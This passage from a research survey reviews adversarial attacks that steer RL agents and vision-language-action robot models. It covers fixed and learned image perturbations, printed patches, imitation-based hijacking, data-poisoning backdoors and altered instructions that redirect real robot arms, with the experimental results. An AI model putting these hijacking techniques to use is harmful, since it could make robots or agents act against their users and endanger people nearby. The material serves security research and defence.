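The losses also show a problem with measuring success in pixels. At 25 steps, the strongest pattern took the car off its path, yet its loss was only about a sixth lower than the nearly useless pattern's. One reason is that the loss is a sum that includes the early steps, when the car can't have reached the target yet. Another is that the car covers only a small part of each picture, which is mostly road and grass.

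### Leading an agent away from its goal

A fixed perturbation can work for far longer than 25 steps if the attacker doesn't care where the victim goes. In *Consistent Attack*, Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues (2022) studied agents that navigate simulated buildings using a camera. The agent has up to 500 actions to reach a given point. The attacker adds the same perturbation to every image, as a sticker on the lens might.

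Ying and colleagues computed the perturbation from only five recorded journeys. For agents with a depth camera, the success rate fell from 80% to 1% in one set of buildings and from 92% to 5% in another. In a third set it fell only from 93% to 49%, but it fell to 16% when they used 15 recorded journeys and a different version of the attack.

Some of the attacked agents ended up far from their goal, but the attack was untargeted because the attacker hadn't chosen where they would go. An agent can miss its goal by ending up in many other places, so the 500 steps shouldn't be read as a horizon over which the attacker steered the agents.

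The method could in principle serve a targeted attack, because its mathematics works for any reward. Ying and colleagues show that a fixed perturbation δ should change along the gradient

∇J(δ) = 1/(1−γ) · E[Q(s,a) ∇ log π(a|s+δ)],

where J is the total reward, the average covers the states and actions that occur under attack, and Q(s,a) is the future reward after action a in state s, with the perturbation still in place. An attacker who wanted the agent in a certain room could replace the victim's reward with one for being in that room, and follow the gradient upwards instead of downwards.

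Two obstacles make it hard to lure the agent to a chosen room. First, the simpler version of the attack learns only from whether the agent reached its goal. An unattacked agent usually does, which gives the attacker plenty of examples, but it may never visit the attacker's room, which leaves the attack nothing to learn from. A reward that grows as the agent gets nearer to the room would help. The second obstacle is harder to remove. The theory section assumed that the attacker can choose a separate false observation for each state, but here the attacker must use the same perturbation in every state. A change that makes the agent turn left at one door may make it do something unhelpful to the attacker at the next.

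### Steering into danger from recordings alone

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker with a broader target, any violation of a safety rule, and much less information. The victims had learned to earn reward while obeying limits such as a maximum speed. The attacker had 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a copy of the environment to practise in, but it was not told the safety rules, had no access to the victim's network, and could not test perturbations on the victim beforehand.

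The attacker trains three networks:

- A danger score, which learns to give −1 to states from the recordings and +1 to states that the attacker's own agent visits while practising.
- A substitute for the victim, which is that same practising agent at the end of its training.
- A model of the environment, which predicts the next observation from the current one and an action.

At each time step, the attacker searches for a false observation that would make the substitute take an action leading to a high danger score, then shows it to the real victim. The search takes 25 gradient steps and looks only one time step ahead. Unlike the enchanting attack, this attack does not involve planning a path to a distant state. It relies on each induced action leaving the victim in a worse position before the next one.

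Four of the tasks involved a simulated car or drone and lasted up to 300 steps. In the Circle tasks, the vehicle must not cross a boundary on either side. In the Run tasks, it must stay in a corridor and below a speed limit. At the largest budgets in the main comparison, average violations per episode in Circle rose from 1.1 to 125 for the car and from 0.2 to 55 for the drone; in Run, they rose from 0.1 to 257 for the car and from 0 to 256 for the drone. Each step counts for at most one violation, so the attacker kept both vehicles in the Run tasks breaking the rules for about 85% of the maximum episode length.

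This control lasts a long time, but the target region is very large. In Circle, anywhere beyond a line counts, and the attacker doesn't choose where the vehicle crosses it. In Run, the total doesn't distinguish leaving the corridor from only going too fast. The drone's reward in Run rose from 829 to 964 as the attack grew stronger, which would be consistent with the drone mostly speeding.

Fan and colleagues also tested whether the danger score guided the attack. They retrained the score with shuffled labels, so that it no longer distinguished safe recordings from practice, and left the rest of the attack unchanged. For this test they used the victim's own gradient instead of the substitute's. The table compares violations per episode under this attack and the full attack, both with a budget of ε = 0.10.

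| Task | Random noise | Shuffled score, victim's gradient | True score, victim's gradient | True score, substitute's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Circle | 39 | 53 | 101 | 97 |
| Car, Run | 34 | 50 | 70 | 59 |
| Drone, Circle | 12 | 15 | 69 | 43 |
| Drone, Run | 129 | 84 | 267 | 66 |

The true score caused more violations than the shuffled one in every task, so the attack did more than disturb the victim. The last two columns also separate two kinds of failure that could not be told apart in the enchanting attack, because both columns use the same danger score and model of the environment and differ only in the attacker's knowledge of the victim. This difference had almost no effect for the car in Circle, but for the drone in Run, violations fell from 267 to 66, fewer than random noise caused. The attacker had a good idea of which states to push the drone toward, but not of which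 false observations would get it there.

The attacker doesn't need recordings of the victim. Fan and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings of a different agent trained on the same task, for 11 pairs of agents at three budgets each. The median number of violations was 1.03 times that of the original attack. For the car in Run, some attacks worked only with the other agent's recordings, because the victim's recordings had failed to produce a useful danger score.

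The fifth task, driving on a simulated road in MetaDrive, had the longest horizon of these experiments, at 1,001 steps. The only violation was driving faster than 10 km/h. The attack raised the average from 0.01 to 12 violations per episode while the reward hardly changed. Twelve steps is few compared with the Run tasks, but this doesn't show that the attack loses control over long episodes, because Fan and colleagues didn't vary the horizon within a task. The budgets also differed, at most 0.007 in MetaDrive and 0.20 in Run, and applied to observations with different scales.

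## Experiments that impose a whole behaviour

The enchanting attack has to predict where a long series of actions will lead. An attacker with a target policy can skip this prediction, because the policy supplies an action for whatever state the victim reaches. Each time, the attacker only has to make the victim take that action, or one close enough to it.

### A new goal in Pong

Tretschk and colleagues placed a second network in front of a DQN that played Pong. This perturbing network takes the four most recent screens and outputs a change to each of their 28,224 pixel values, and the victim DQN receives the altered screens. Together, the two networks map screens to Q-values, so the attacker can train them like an ordinary DQN on a new reward, updating only the perturbing network's weights.

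The new reward was one point each time the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's line, whether or not the opponent's paddle was there. The budget limited the Euclidean size of the whole perturbation to about 2.8, enough to turn eight pixels from black to white or to shift every number in the input by about 1.7% of its range. The changes were visible but would not have bothered a human player.

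The experiment used eight victims, three downloaded and five trained for the study, each with its own perturbing network. Each victim played for 40,000 frames from five different random starts. Without an attack, the victims hit the centre about 100 times in that period, as a by-product of trying to win. Under attack, they hit it far more often, matching five agents trained from scratch to hit the centre.

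The 40,000 frames were split into many separate rallies. The unattacked victims finished more than 100 points ahead in that time, which takes about five games, and every point starts with a new serve. An attacker who loses control of one rally can therefore start again with the next. The experiment shows that the attacker could keep regaining control for as long as the test lasted, which is easier than keeping a single chain of actions intact.

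Tretschk and colleagues also tried a simpler attack, in which one of the agents trained to hit the centre chose an action at each step and FGSM computed a perturbation to make the victim take it. Against the five victims trained for the study, the action success rate was 86% to 95%, and the attack produced about as many centre hits as the perturbing network. The rate fell to 49% to 61% against the downloaded victims, and the attack produced far fewer centre hits, although the perturbing network still worked on them.

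A larger budget would not have helped FGSM. Its action success rate peaked at a perturbation size one tenth of the perturbing network's limit, probably because FGSM's linear approximation becomes inaccurate for larger steps. Tretschk and colleagues suspect that the downloaded victims were more resistant because they had trained for longer (200 million frames instead of 80 million) and with a different schedule of random exploration.

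### One fixed mask per action

Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *CopyCAT*, asked how simple such an attack could be. Their attacker prepares one mask for each joystick action, a fixed pattern that should make the victim take that action whatever is on the screen. For an action a, the attacker records 10,000 screens of the victim's normal play and looks for the mask δₐ that maximises the average of

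log π(a | oₜ + δₐ, earlier screens) − α‖δₐ‖₂,

where oₜ is the newest screen and no pixel may change by more than ε. The second term keeps the mask faint, and a larger α makes it fainter. (The paper prints a plus sign before α, which would reward stronger masks.)

During the game, the target policy receives the real screen and selects an action, and the attacker adds the mask for that action. This takes no optimisation, so it is fast enough to run in real time. The masks never change, but the attack is closed-loop because the choice of mask depends on the state the victim has reached. The attacker alters only the newest screen as it arrives. Earlier attacks altered all four screens in the victim's input, which Hussenot and colleagues consider unrealistic because it requires access to the agent's memory.

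The victims were DQN agents, and the target policy came from Rainbow, which scores higher than DQN in the three games tested: Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid. A successful attack should raise the victim's score to Rainbow's level. Each result is an average over five victims, each playing 80 games.

In Space Invaders, one set of masks had an action success rate of about 85%, but the victims never reached Rainbow's score. Stronger masks, with an ε of at least 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the rate above 99%, and the victims then matched Rainbow's score. FGSM's success rate peaked at about 75% in Space Invaders, and it did not reproduce Rainbow's score in any of the games.

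At an 85% success rate, the victim departs from the target policy about once every seven decisions, compared with about once every hundred at 99%. A single wrong move can lose a life in Space Invaders, which probably explains why the difference mattered there. Success rates of 86% to 95% were enough in Pong, so 99% is not a general requirement. Wrong moves matter less in Pong because some of its joystick actions are duplicates and the paddle often has time to recover.

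The success rate also includes steps where the attacker achieved nothing, because DQN and Rainbow agents sometimes choose the same action anyway. An attacker would learn more from the success rate on only those steps where the two agents disagree and the choice of action matters.

Since both agents had trained for the same game, Hussenot and colleagues repeated the test on a DQN with random weights, which plays nothing like Rainbow. This DQN was easier to control than a trained one, and FGSM now did at least as well as the masks. They also tried an attack in Air Raid without access to the victim's weights. For each action, the attacker computed 100 candidate masks on four other DQN agents and kept the one that worked best on the victim. This attack worked, but less well than the original.

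### A target learned from preferences

Both of these attacks need a reward or a finished policy that describes the desired behaviour. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, start from comparisons instead. A judge looks at two short clips of an agent and picks the one closer to what the attacker wants. A reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each moment a score r and assuming that

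P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σr₁) / [exp(Σr₁) + exp(Σr₂)].

For example, if the scores add up to 3 for the first clip and 2 for the second, the model predicts a 73% probability that the judge will prefer the first. In the experiments, the judge was a program rather than a person, and it compared the clips by the true reward of the attacker's task. The attack needed between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons per task, which a person could provide.

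The attack trains three more networks alongside the reward model:

- An intention policy learns to earn the predicted reward by acting directly, without going through the victim.
- An adversary learns to alter the victim's observations so that the victim's action probabilities come close to those of the intention policy. This step uses the victim's gradient.
- A weighting network decides how much each state should count in the adversary's training.

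The intention policy guides the attack, but it learns what to do only in the states it visits, and an imperfectly controlled victim may end up in others. Bai and colleagues therefore let the attacked victim begin each training episode and hand over to the intention policy at a random step, so that the policy also trains from states the attack leads to. Without the handover, success fell from 99% to 68% in one task and from 81% to 26% in another. Removing the weighting network mattered much less, and helped slightly in one of the four tasks.

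The victim agents controlled simulated robot arms in Meta-World, a collection of tasks such as opening a drawer or turning a tap. In one set of tests, the attack aimed to make the arm bring an object to a place far from its proper goal, and succeeded if the object ended up within 5 cm of that place. Success rates ranged from 72.5% to 97.5% across eight tasks, while random noise never succeeded. SA-RL, the learned attack described earlier, did better in only two of the tasks, even though it received the true reward.

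This is stronger evidence that an attacker can control the destination than the Atari tests of the enchanting attack. The 5 cm tolerance has a clear meaning, the measure covers only the object that matters, and the random-noise baseline rules out success by luck.

In another set of tests, the attacker made each arm do the opposite of what it had learned, such as closing a window instead of opening it. Success rates ranged from 77.5% to 99%.

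Bai and colleagues also attacked two Decision Transformers, agents that learn from recorded behaviour and predict actions as a language model predicts words. The attacks made a simulated cheetah run backwards and do a push-up, and made a two-legged walker balance on one foot and appear to dance. The paper shows these results as picture sequences without success rates, so they demonstrate that the behaviours are possible but not how reliably the attacker can produce them.

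### A target learned from demonstrations

In the Behaviour Imitation Attack of Yamabe and colleagues, the attacker records the desired behaviour a few times and trains a network to falsify observations until the victim's behaviour looks like the recordings. The attack needs neither the victim's gradient nor a reward for the target behaviour. It applies the theorem described earlier.

Yamabe and colleagues tested it on five pairs of opposed Meta-World tasks, again making each arm do the opposite of its own task. The victims were PPO agents with observations of 39 numbers and actions of four. The attacker could shift each observed number by up to 0.3 standard deviations of its normal variation (ε = 0.3) and had 20 recorded episodes of an agent trained for the target task.

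The attack had a black-box version and a no-box version, which has no access to the victim's actions. The table gives the average reward over 50 episodes for the attacker's chosen task. The last column gives the share of episodes in which the black-box attack completed that task.

| Imposed task | Agent trained for it | Imitation, black-box | Imitation, no-box | Step-by-step PGD | Random noise | Task completed |
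|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 4,543 | 3,962 | 4,036 | 1,666 | 947 | 72% |
| Open window | 4,508 | 566 | 557 | 515 | 322 | 12% |
| Close drawer | 4,868 | 4,760 | 4,626 | 2,891 | 1,069 | 100% |
| Open drawer | 4,713 | 1,556 | 1,445 | 953 | 841 | 0% |
| Close tap | 4,754 | 3,316 | 3,041 | 1,092 | 897 | 68% |
| Open tap | 4,544 | 3,031 | 2,718 | 2,541 | 1,372 | 12% |
| Press handle | 4,546 | 4,631 | 4,627 | 1,994 | 1,865 | 100% |
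| Pull handle | 4,442 | 4,268 | 4,193 | 2,198 | 1,426 | 100% |
| Lock door | 3,845 | 2,043 | 1,906 | 640 | 589 | 50% |
| Unlock door | 4,690 | 3,336 | 3,123 | 531 | 391 | 64% |

The no-box attack did almost as well as the black-box one. Yamabe and colleagues attribute this to the lack of randomness in these tasks, which makes the missing actions easy to infer. The attack did about as well with four recorded episodes as with 20, but worse with one, probably because the starting positions vary. Training took about six hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU.

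SA-RL, which received the imposed task's reward instead of demonstrations, gave similar results in most rows. A few demonstrations can therefore replace a reward that may be hard to write down.

### Why perturbing one step at a time fell short

The PGD attacker in the table had more information than the imitation attacker, because it had access to both the victim's weights and the target policy. At each step, it searched for the false observation that would bring the victim's action closest to the target policy's action. It still earned only 1,666 for closing the window, while the imitation attacker earned about 4,000.

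Yamabe and colleagues found that in many states the victim's action remained far from the target even after PGD had finished. Their explanation is that the attack treats each step separately, so it can't prepare for states where the budget will be too small.

An attacker that learns from whole episodes can work around such states. Suppose the arm has to pass to the left of a handle, but no false observation within the budget makes the victim move left once it is near. A step-by-step attacker waits until the target policy would move left, fails to induce the move, and the arm hits the handle. The attacker that learns from whole episodes can learn to induce the move while the arm is still far from the handle, where the victim will make it.

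Foresight would matter much less if the budget were large enough to induce the right action in every state. PGD did well on the simulated robot Ant at large budgets, which fits this explanation. It did not do well on HalfCheetah and Hopper at large budgets, so some actions may remain unavailable for those victims. PGD may also have missed useful perturbations that a better search would have found, and the experiments do not separate this effect from that of its lack of foresight.

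### Which behaviours were out of reach

Trying to make the victim open the window earned a reward of about 560 out of a possible 4,508, not much more than the 322 from random noise. SA-RL and PA-AD, which had access to the reward for opening the window, also earned only around 500. Yamabe and colleagues argue that in this task, and in the drawer-opening and door-locking tasks, the target behaviour is too different from the victim's own, so the attacker needs actions that the victim rarely takes, in states that it rarely visits.

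Imitating a weaker agent did not help with opening the window. The attack scored 585 when the recordings came from an agent that scored only 2,076. In the easier task of closing the window, the attack scored close to the agent it imitated at every level, with 777 against the agent's 803 and 3,298 against 3,389.

Distance can't be the whole explanation, however. The same two agents seem to have swapped roles, since the agent trained to open the window has the same score as victim and as model. A symmetric measure of the distance between their behaviours is the same whichever agent is the victim, yet the attacker could usually make the opener close the window and rarely make the closer open it.

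Some tasks are also physically harder than their opposites. An arm can close a drawer by pushing it, but to open one it has to catch the handle and pull. Even so, the attack made the agent pull the side handle successfully in every episode.

The action sets from the theory section explain the results better. The attack's success depends on how the victim's network responds to false observations within the budget, and the victim's normal behaviour is only a rough guide to that. The DQN with random weights behaved nothing like Rainbow, but small perturbations could make it take any action, so the attacker could impose Rainbow's behaviour on it.

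A failed attack also doesn't prove that a behaviour is out of reach. Bai and colleagues made their victims open the window in 77.5% of episodes and the drawer in 85.5%, while the best of the other attacks managed 17% and 3% against the same victims. Had they tested only those other attacks, both behaviours would have looked impossible. Their victims were trained with SAC and their attacker used the gradient, so the result doesn't show that the PPO agents of Yamabe and colleagues would have opened the window too. But it does mean that the low figures in the table measure only how the attacks tested did against those agents.

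### Forcing one part of an action

Agents that receive images are harder to attack without the gradient than robot arms that receive 39 numbers. Yamabe and colleagues compared coordinate and image inputs in MiniGrid, where an agent walks through a small grid to a goal. They deliberately trained the victims to play only moderately well, and the attacker tried to make them play as well as possible. When the victim received its coordinates on an 8 × 8 grid, the imitation attack raised its reward from 0.44 to 0.94, close to the maximum of 0.96. When it received an image, the same attack raised the reward only from 0.37 to 0.48, while PA-AD, which uses the gradient, reached 0.92.

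*SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) attacks image-based agents without using their gradients. The attacker trains a "shadow" critic to estimate the victim's future reward from the altered image and the resulting action, then uses the critic's gradient to train a network that generates perturbations. The attacker also trains in a learned model of the environment, which reduces the number of real steps required from 800,000 to 160,000.

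In the main experiments the attacker tried to lower reward, but one experiment tested a form of targeted control. The victims were simulated robots that drove their joints by choosing several numbers between −1 and 1 at each step. The attacker picked one of these numbers and tried to keep it within a range of width 0.2.

| Task | Controlled number | Range | PGD | Critic attack | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
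| Cheetah Run | 4th of 6 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 60.8% | 68.1% | 96.6% |
| Walker Walk | 5th of 6 | −0.6 to −0.4 | 37.2% | 53.2% | 91.3% |
| Walker Run | 2nd of 6 | −0.7 to −0.5 | 58.0% | 64.5% | 95.6% |
| Reacher Hard | 2nd of 2 | 0.0 to 0.2 | 46.2% | 57.4% | 93.2% |
| Hopper Stand | 3rd of 4 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 76.6% | 84.5% | 98.8% |

These success rates are high for an attacker without the victim's weights, but they fall well short of control over a path. The target range covers a tenth of the possible values for one number in the action. If a robot's action has six numbers, the attacker leaves the other five free. Holding all six within ranges of the same width would confine the action to a millionth of the possible combinations.

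The range also stays the same at every step. A robot walking along a chosen path has to vary its joint forces in rhythm and react to its own position, so an attacker would have to induce different actions in different states. Holding a leg joint at nearly constant force might make the robot fall, and every step would still count as a success. Huang, Jin and colleagues do not compare their success rates with how often the unattacked victim's action already falls within the range, so some of the successes may have occurred without the attack. Their result is closer to an action-targeted perturbation repeated many times than to an imposed behaviour.

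### Control over whole episodes

In the experiments that imposed a behaviour, the attacker often kept control until the end. The Pong victims continued to collect centre hits over 40,000 frames, the Space Invaders victims played entire games at Rainbow's level, and the robot arms completed some of the imposed tasks in every episode.

Running robots provide a harder test because they have to keep their balance throughout. Yamabe and colleagues trained a Hopper agent to earn a moderate reward of 1,405, as a designer might limit a car's speed for safety. The imitation attack made it copy a faster agent and raised its reward to 3,198, compared with the faster agent's 3,513. The standard deviation over 50 episodes was 9, and it would have been much larger if the attack had lost control partway through some of them.

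All of these attacks are closed-loop, and a good target policy includes the corrections needed to get back on course after a perturbation fails. The attacker's control therefore need not weaken over a longer episode, as long as the victim stays in states where the attacker can induce suitable actions.

When control fails, it may fail from the start of an episode. In the window-closing and drawer-closing tasks, Yamabe and colleagues found that rewards varied widely at small budgets because some episodes succeeded completely and others failed completely. They suspect that certain starting positions require actions the victim rarely takes. Rewards varied less as the budget grew. The split at small budgets resembles the extreme case in the theory section, in which all the failures occur in the same episodes.

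None of these studies varied the episode length, H, while keeping the target fixed, so they show that control can last but not how it changes with H. Measuring that would require counting episodes that fail at the start separately from those in which the attacker loses control later.

### When the score and the behaviour differ

Most of these experiments judge behaviour by reward. Hussenot and colleagues defend this by citing an argument from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its actions. The argument is that reward is the most compact description of what an agent does. Their test is also stricter than checking whether an attack lowers the score. There are far fewer ways to play Space Invaders as well as Rainbow than to play it badly, so a victim that suddenly plays that well is probably following Rainbow's choices, though it could reach the same score in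 a different way.

In Pong, the score is less of a problem because the attacker's goal was the centre hits, so it doesn't matter how the paddle moved between them.

In Meta-World, a higher reward did not always mean a higher success rate, evidently because an arm can collect a good deal of reward without finishing the task. The black-box attack earned similar rewards for opening the tap (3,031) and closing it (3,316), but completed the first task in 12% of episodes and the second in 68%. It earned less for locking the door (2,043) but succeeded half the time. For opening the drawer, it earned 1,556 without succeeding once, while random noise earned 841.

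A closed window counts as a success however the arm closed it, so success rates don't measure whether the victim acts as the target policy would. Checking that requires comparing the states they visit and the actions they take. Success rates are enough if the attacker only wants the window closed.

On HalfCheetah, the attack that imitated the target policy less closely even scored higher. SA-RL scored 4,023 and the imitation attack 3,602. The target policy itself earned 3,688, so a victim that copied it perfectly would have scored 335 points less than SA-RL. SA-RL only had to make the robot run fast, so it could leave a good stride unchanged and exceed the target policy's speed.

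## Tests on robot-control models and physical machines

At each step, a vision-language-action (VLA) model takes the current camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and returns the robot's next movement, or a short sequence of movements. For a robot arm, a movement usually consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. The robot moves, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats.

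Most VLA models learn by copying recorded demonstrations, not by trial and error, so they aren't reinforcement-learning agents. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* that attacks based on reward estimates don't carry over to such policies. For example, the attacker has no Q-values to use to identify the worst action. But the trained network is still a fixed policy, so the same limit on the attacker applies. Kalra and colleagues cut average task success by at least 65% by adding one precomputed perturbation to every camera image.

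Unlike a Pong agent, a VLA model can follow many instructions, so an attacker can find out how it would carry out a different task by giving it a different instruction. The model then serves as its own target policy. The attacker still has to find a false image that makes the model behave as if it had received the other instruction.

### AttackVLA: failure without a chosen task

In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran six existing attacks on three vision-language-action models in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. Five attacks altered the image and one altered the instruction. All aimed to make the robot fail its task or stand still. Li and colleagues found no existing attack that made a robot carry out a long sequence of actions chosen by the attacker.

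One of the six, the Targeted Manipulation Attack (TMA), uses a patch (a printed pattern in the camera's view) to induce a chosen action, but Li and colleagues counted it as successful whenever the robot failed its task. By that measure, it succeeded in 100% of runs against the model OpenVLA, 55% against SpatialVLA and 25% against π₀-FAST. Another attack, FreezeVLA, kept the arm still in 95%, 73% and 60% of runs against the same models, respectively. Holding an arm still requires control over its actions, but the attacker only needs to induce the same action at every step.

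A real Franka arm controlled by π₀-FAST failed in 42.5% of trials with a printed TMA patch. Some of these failures may have been unrelated to the patch, because a version of the same model that Li and colleagues had retrained for another experiment failed 40% of the time under normal conditions.

The retrained version contained a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data and later sets off with a trigger. This version carried out the attacker's chosen sequence in 50% of trials on the real arm. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached 78.2% in simulation by poisoning 1% of the data. Li and colleagues argue that backdoors suit this purpose better because training can add behaviours that the model lacked.

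That argument holds for behaviours the model has not learned, but it does not rule out using a false image to switch the model between tasks it has learned. Researchers tried this in 2026.

### Redirecting the model's plan

Some VLA models produce an intermediate plan before they move. Depending on the model, the plan is a box around the object to grasp, a line showing the gripper's path, or a list of subtasks. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, tested how much these plans matter by pairing the instruction for one task with the plan for another. GraspVLA carried out the planned task 94% of the time, as often as it normally succeeded, and never carried out the instructed one. In two other models, the plan and the instruction had about equal influence.

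The attack uses a patch that could pass for a tablecloth, optimised so that the model produces the plan and actions for the attacker's task even though it still receives the user's instruction. In simulation, the robot completed the attacker's task in 52.5% of runs on average, ranging from 34% for InstructVLA to 76% for GraspVLA. The rate was 1.6% with random noise and 5.5% with an attack that matched only the actions. The patches worked about as well when the objects were in new positions.

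Varying the size of the patch showed that an attack can make a robot fail at its task without giving the attacker control. When the patch covered about 1.9% of the image, a model called MolmoAct mostly did what the user had asked. At 2.6%, the robot hardly moved. It turned to the attacker's task only when the patch was larger. A researcher who measured only task failure would have counted the 2.6% patch as a successful attack, even though the attacker couldn't yet direct the robot.

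The same difference appeared on a real robot arm. The user told the robot to pick up a carrot, and the attacker wanted it to pick up a knife. A printed patch changed the plan at least once in 13 of 15 trials, but the robot picked up the knife in only five. When objects standing on the patch covered parts of it, the attack succeeded in 34% to 38% of 50 trials, depending on how the patch was made.

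### Targets that go stale

To build such a patch, an attacker records the robot doing the target task and adjusts the patch until the model's outputs match the recorded actions. But the patch also changes where the robot goes. After a few slightly different movements, the arm is in a position that isn't in the recording, where the recorded action may no longer be right.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, address this with a method called TRACO, which works in rounds:

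1. The attacker runs the robot with the current perturbation and records the states it reaches.
2. At those states, the attacker gives the model the unaltered image and the attacker's instruction, and records its response as the new target.
3. The attacker adjusts the perturbation towards the new targets and runs the robot again.

TRACO also compares each run with a successful run of the target task to find where the robot first strays too far, which in LIBERO means more than 4 cm. It focuses training on that point while still training on the earlier steps, so that fixing a failed grasp doesn't spoil the approach that led to it.

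The table shows how often one VLA model, PI, completed the attacker's task in LIBERO. The perturbation either changed the whole image by at most 8/255 per pixel or filled a patch covering about 3.5% of the image. "New" refers to object layouts the attacker hadn't used to build the perturbation.

| Training targets | Whole image | Whole image, new | Patch | Patch, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 43.6% | 35.2% | 50.4% | 49.6% |
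| Rebuilt for the states reached | 58.4% | 54.8% | 64.8% | 62.4% |
| Rebuilt, and focused on where progress stops | 89.2% | 79.6% | 69.6% | 67.2% |

Rebuilding the targets added 12 to 20 percentage points. The states also have to be current. When Ye and colleagues mixed in states from earlier rounds, success with the whole-image perturbation fell to 36.4%, lower than with fixed targets.

For whole-image perturbations, focusing on the point of failure helped even more than rebuilding. An arm that misses the object can't place it, however well its other movements match the target. This is why an average such as the action success rate predicted the outcome poorly in the Atari experiments. In one scene, three perturbations matched the recorded actions more closely than TRACO's, yet all three failed when the robot ran.

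Across five models, TRACO raised the average success of whole-image attacks from 46.9% to 85.2%. Patch attacks improved only from 46.6% to 53.5%, and did slightly worse on one model. The 46.9% came from an older action-matching attack that was given a complete task to imitate. Li and colleagues had listed attacks of this kind among those that cause only failure, so part of what changed in 2026 was the attacker's goal.

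TRACO is closed-loop only while the attacker builds the perturbation. The perturbation stays fixed during the attack, whereas the enchanting attack computes a new one at every step. Leading an agent to a chosen room with a fixed perturbation looked difficult, but such control is probably easier with VLA models because, once the perturbation has switched the model to the attacker's task, the model uses its observations to correct its own movements. This reliance on the model also limits the attacker to tasks the model can do, and Ye and colleagues note that the rebuilt targets may be useless in states from which the model can't recover.

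They also tested a printed patch on a real SO-101 arm. The robot was told to pick up a toy bee, and the attacker wanted it to pick up a watch instead. Without a patch, the robot picked up the bee in all 15 trials, and it picked up the watch in 14 of 15 when told to. With the TRACO patch on the wall, it picked up the watch instead of the bee in eight of 15 trials, compared with four of 15 for a patch built with fixed targets. If the two patches were equally good, a difference at least this large would still occur about a quarter of the time, so the experiment shows that redirection works on a real arm but is weak evidence that TRACO improves it.

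### Changing the instruction

Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, altered the instruction and left the image unchanged. This tests the same kind of control as an observation attack, though it isn't one in the sense used so far because the robot sees the scene correctly. The altered instruction must stay close to the original and may not mention the attacker's goal. In their example, a one-letter misspelling of "stove" leads the robot to put a bowl on a plate.

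Their search also evaluates each candidate on the states that it leads to. They explain why with a bound on how far the robot can end up from a reference run that reaches the attacker's goal:

δ_K ≤ L_u · Σ α^(K−1−k) ε_k, with k running from 0 to K−1.

Here K is the number of times the robot queries the model, and δ_K is the distance between the two final states. The mismatch ε_k is the difference between the attacked model's action and the reference action at query k, measured in the state the robot has actually reached. L_u limits how much a change in the action can shift the next state, and α limits how much an existing gap can grow from one query to the next.

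As in the earlier theory, early mismatches have the largest effect if α is above 1, and their effect fades if α is below 1. The bound requires the system to respond smoothly, but in grasping it often doesn't, since a gripper that closes one centimetre short fails to pick up the object.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues attacked nine VLA models in LIBERO. Depending on the model, the robot failed the user's task in 84.4% to 98.4% of episodes and reached the attacker's goal in 83.7% to 98.1%. The two rates differed by at most 1.4 percentage points for each model.

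The experiment's design makes such a small gap more likely. The search tries instructions until one reaches the goal, and the final test uses the same episode. The figures also cover only episodes in which the model could do both tasks when asked directly. They show that a suitable instruction almost always exists for a given scene, but not that it would work in a new one.

All nine models reached the attacker's goal least often in the LIBERO suite with the longest tasks. Their rates there were 2 to 9 points lower than in the suite on spatial relations, but the attacker kept most of its control. Length may not be the reason for the drop, since the longer tasks also have more parts that can go wrong.

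Puthumanaillam and colleagues used a physical SO-100 arm to search for the altered instructions and ran 15 trials per condition on it. The models performed the original tasks reliably with the normal instructions, but their success rate collapsed with the altered ones.

### A patch that stops the arm

Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, use an image-generating model to make patches that look like ordinary pictures. The attacker chooses an action, such as staying still or moving forward, and the patch is meant to make the robot take that action whenever the patch is in view. Their "attack success rate", however, is the share of runs in which the robot fails its task, not the share in which it takes the chosen action.

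Against OpenVLA in simulation, the black-box version of the attack caused failure in 86% of runs. The robot failed in 23.5% of runs with no patch and in 39.5% with a harmless picture in the same place, so a good part of the 86% would occur with any picture. An older black-box attack caused failure in 42.3% of runs, barely more than the harmless picture. A second set of results, labelled "physical", also comes from simulation, using patches made with a model trained on recordings of real robots.

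Han and colleagues also measure how often the robot takes the action the attacker chose, which they call attack precision. This distinguishes controlling the robot from merely disrupting it, but an arm that stays frozen would get a perfect score without completing any task for the attacker.

Han and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a real Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm froze when the printed patch came into view, continued when someone removed the patch, and froze again when the patch returned. They give no success rate for this demonstration.

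Other physical attacks from 2026 also aim only to make the robot fail. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a patterned ball that disrupts the robot's task when someone places it in the workspace. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues build a patch from the first part of a run and leave it in place for the rest. The patch lowered task success in simulation and on real robots.

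### Failure and goal completion side by side

Most of these studies measure either how often the robot fails or how often it reaches the attacker's goal. A dash in the table means that the study's main results don't include that rate.

| Study and attack | Robot | User's task fails | Attacker's goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, TMA patch | Simulated, three models | 25% to 100% | – |
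| Li and colleagues, TMA patch | Real arm | 42.5% | – |
| Han and colleagues, black-box patch | Simulated, OpenVLA | 86% | – |
| Huang and colleagues, TRAP patch | Simulated, three models | – | 34% to 76% |
| Huang and colleagues, TRAP patch | Real arm | – | 33% |
| Ye and colleagues, TRACO patch | Simulated, five models | – | 19% to 70% |
| Ye and colleagues, TRACO patch | Real arm | – | 53% |
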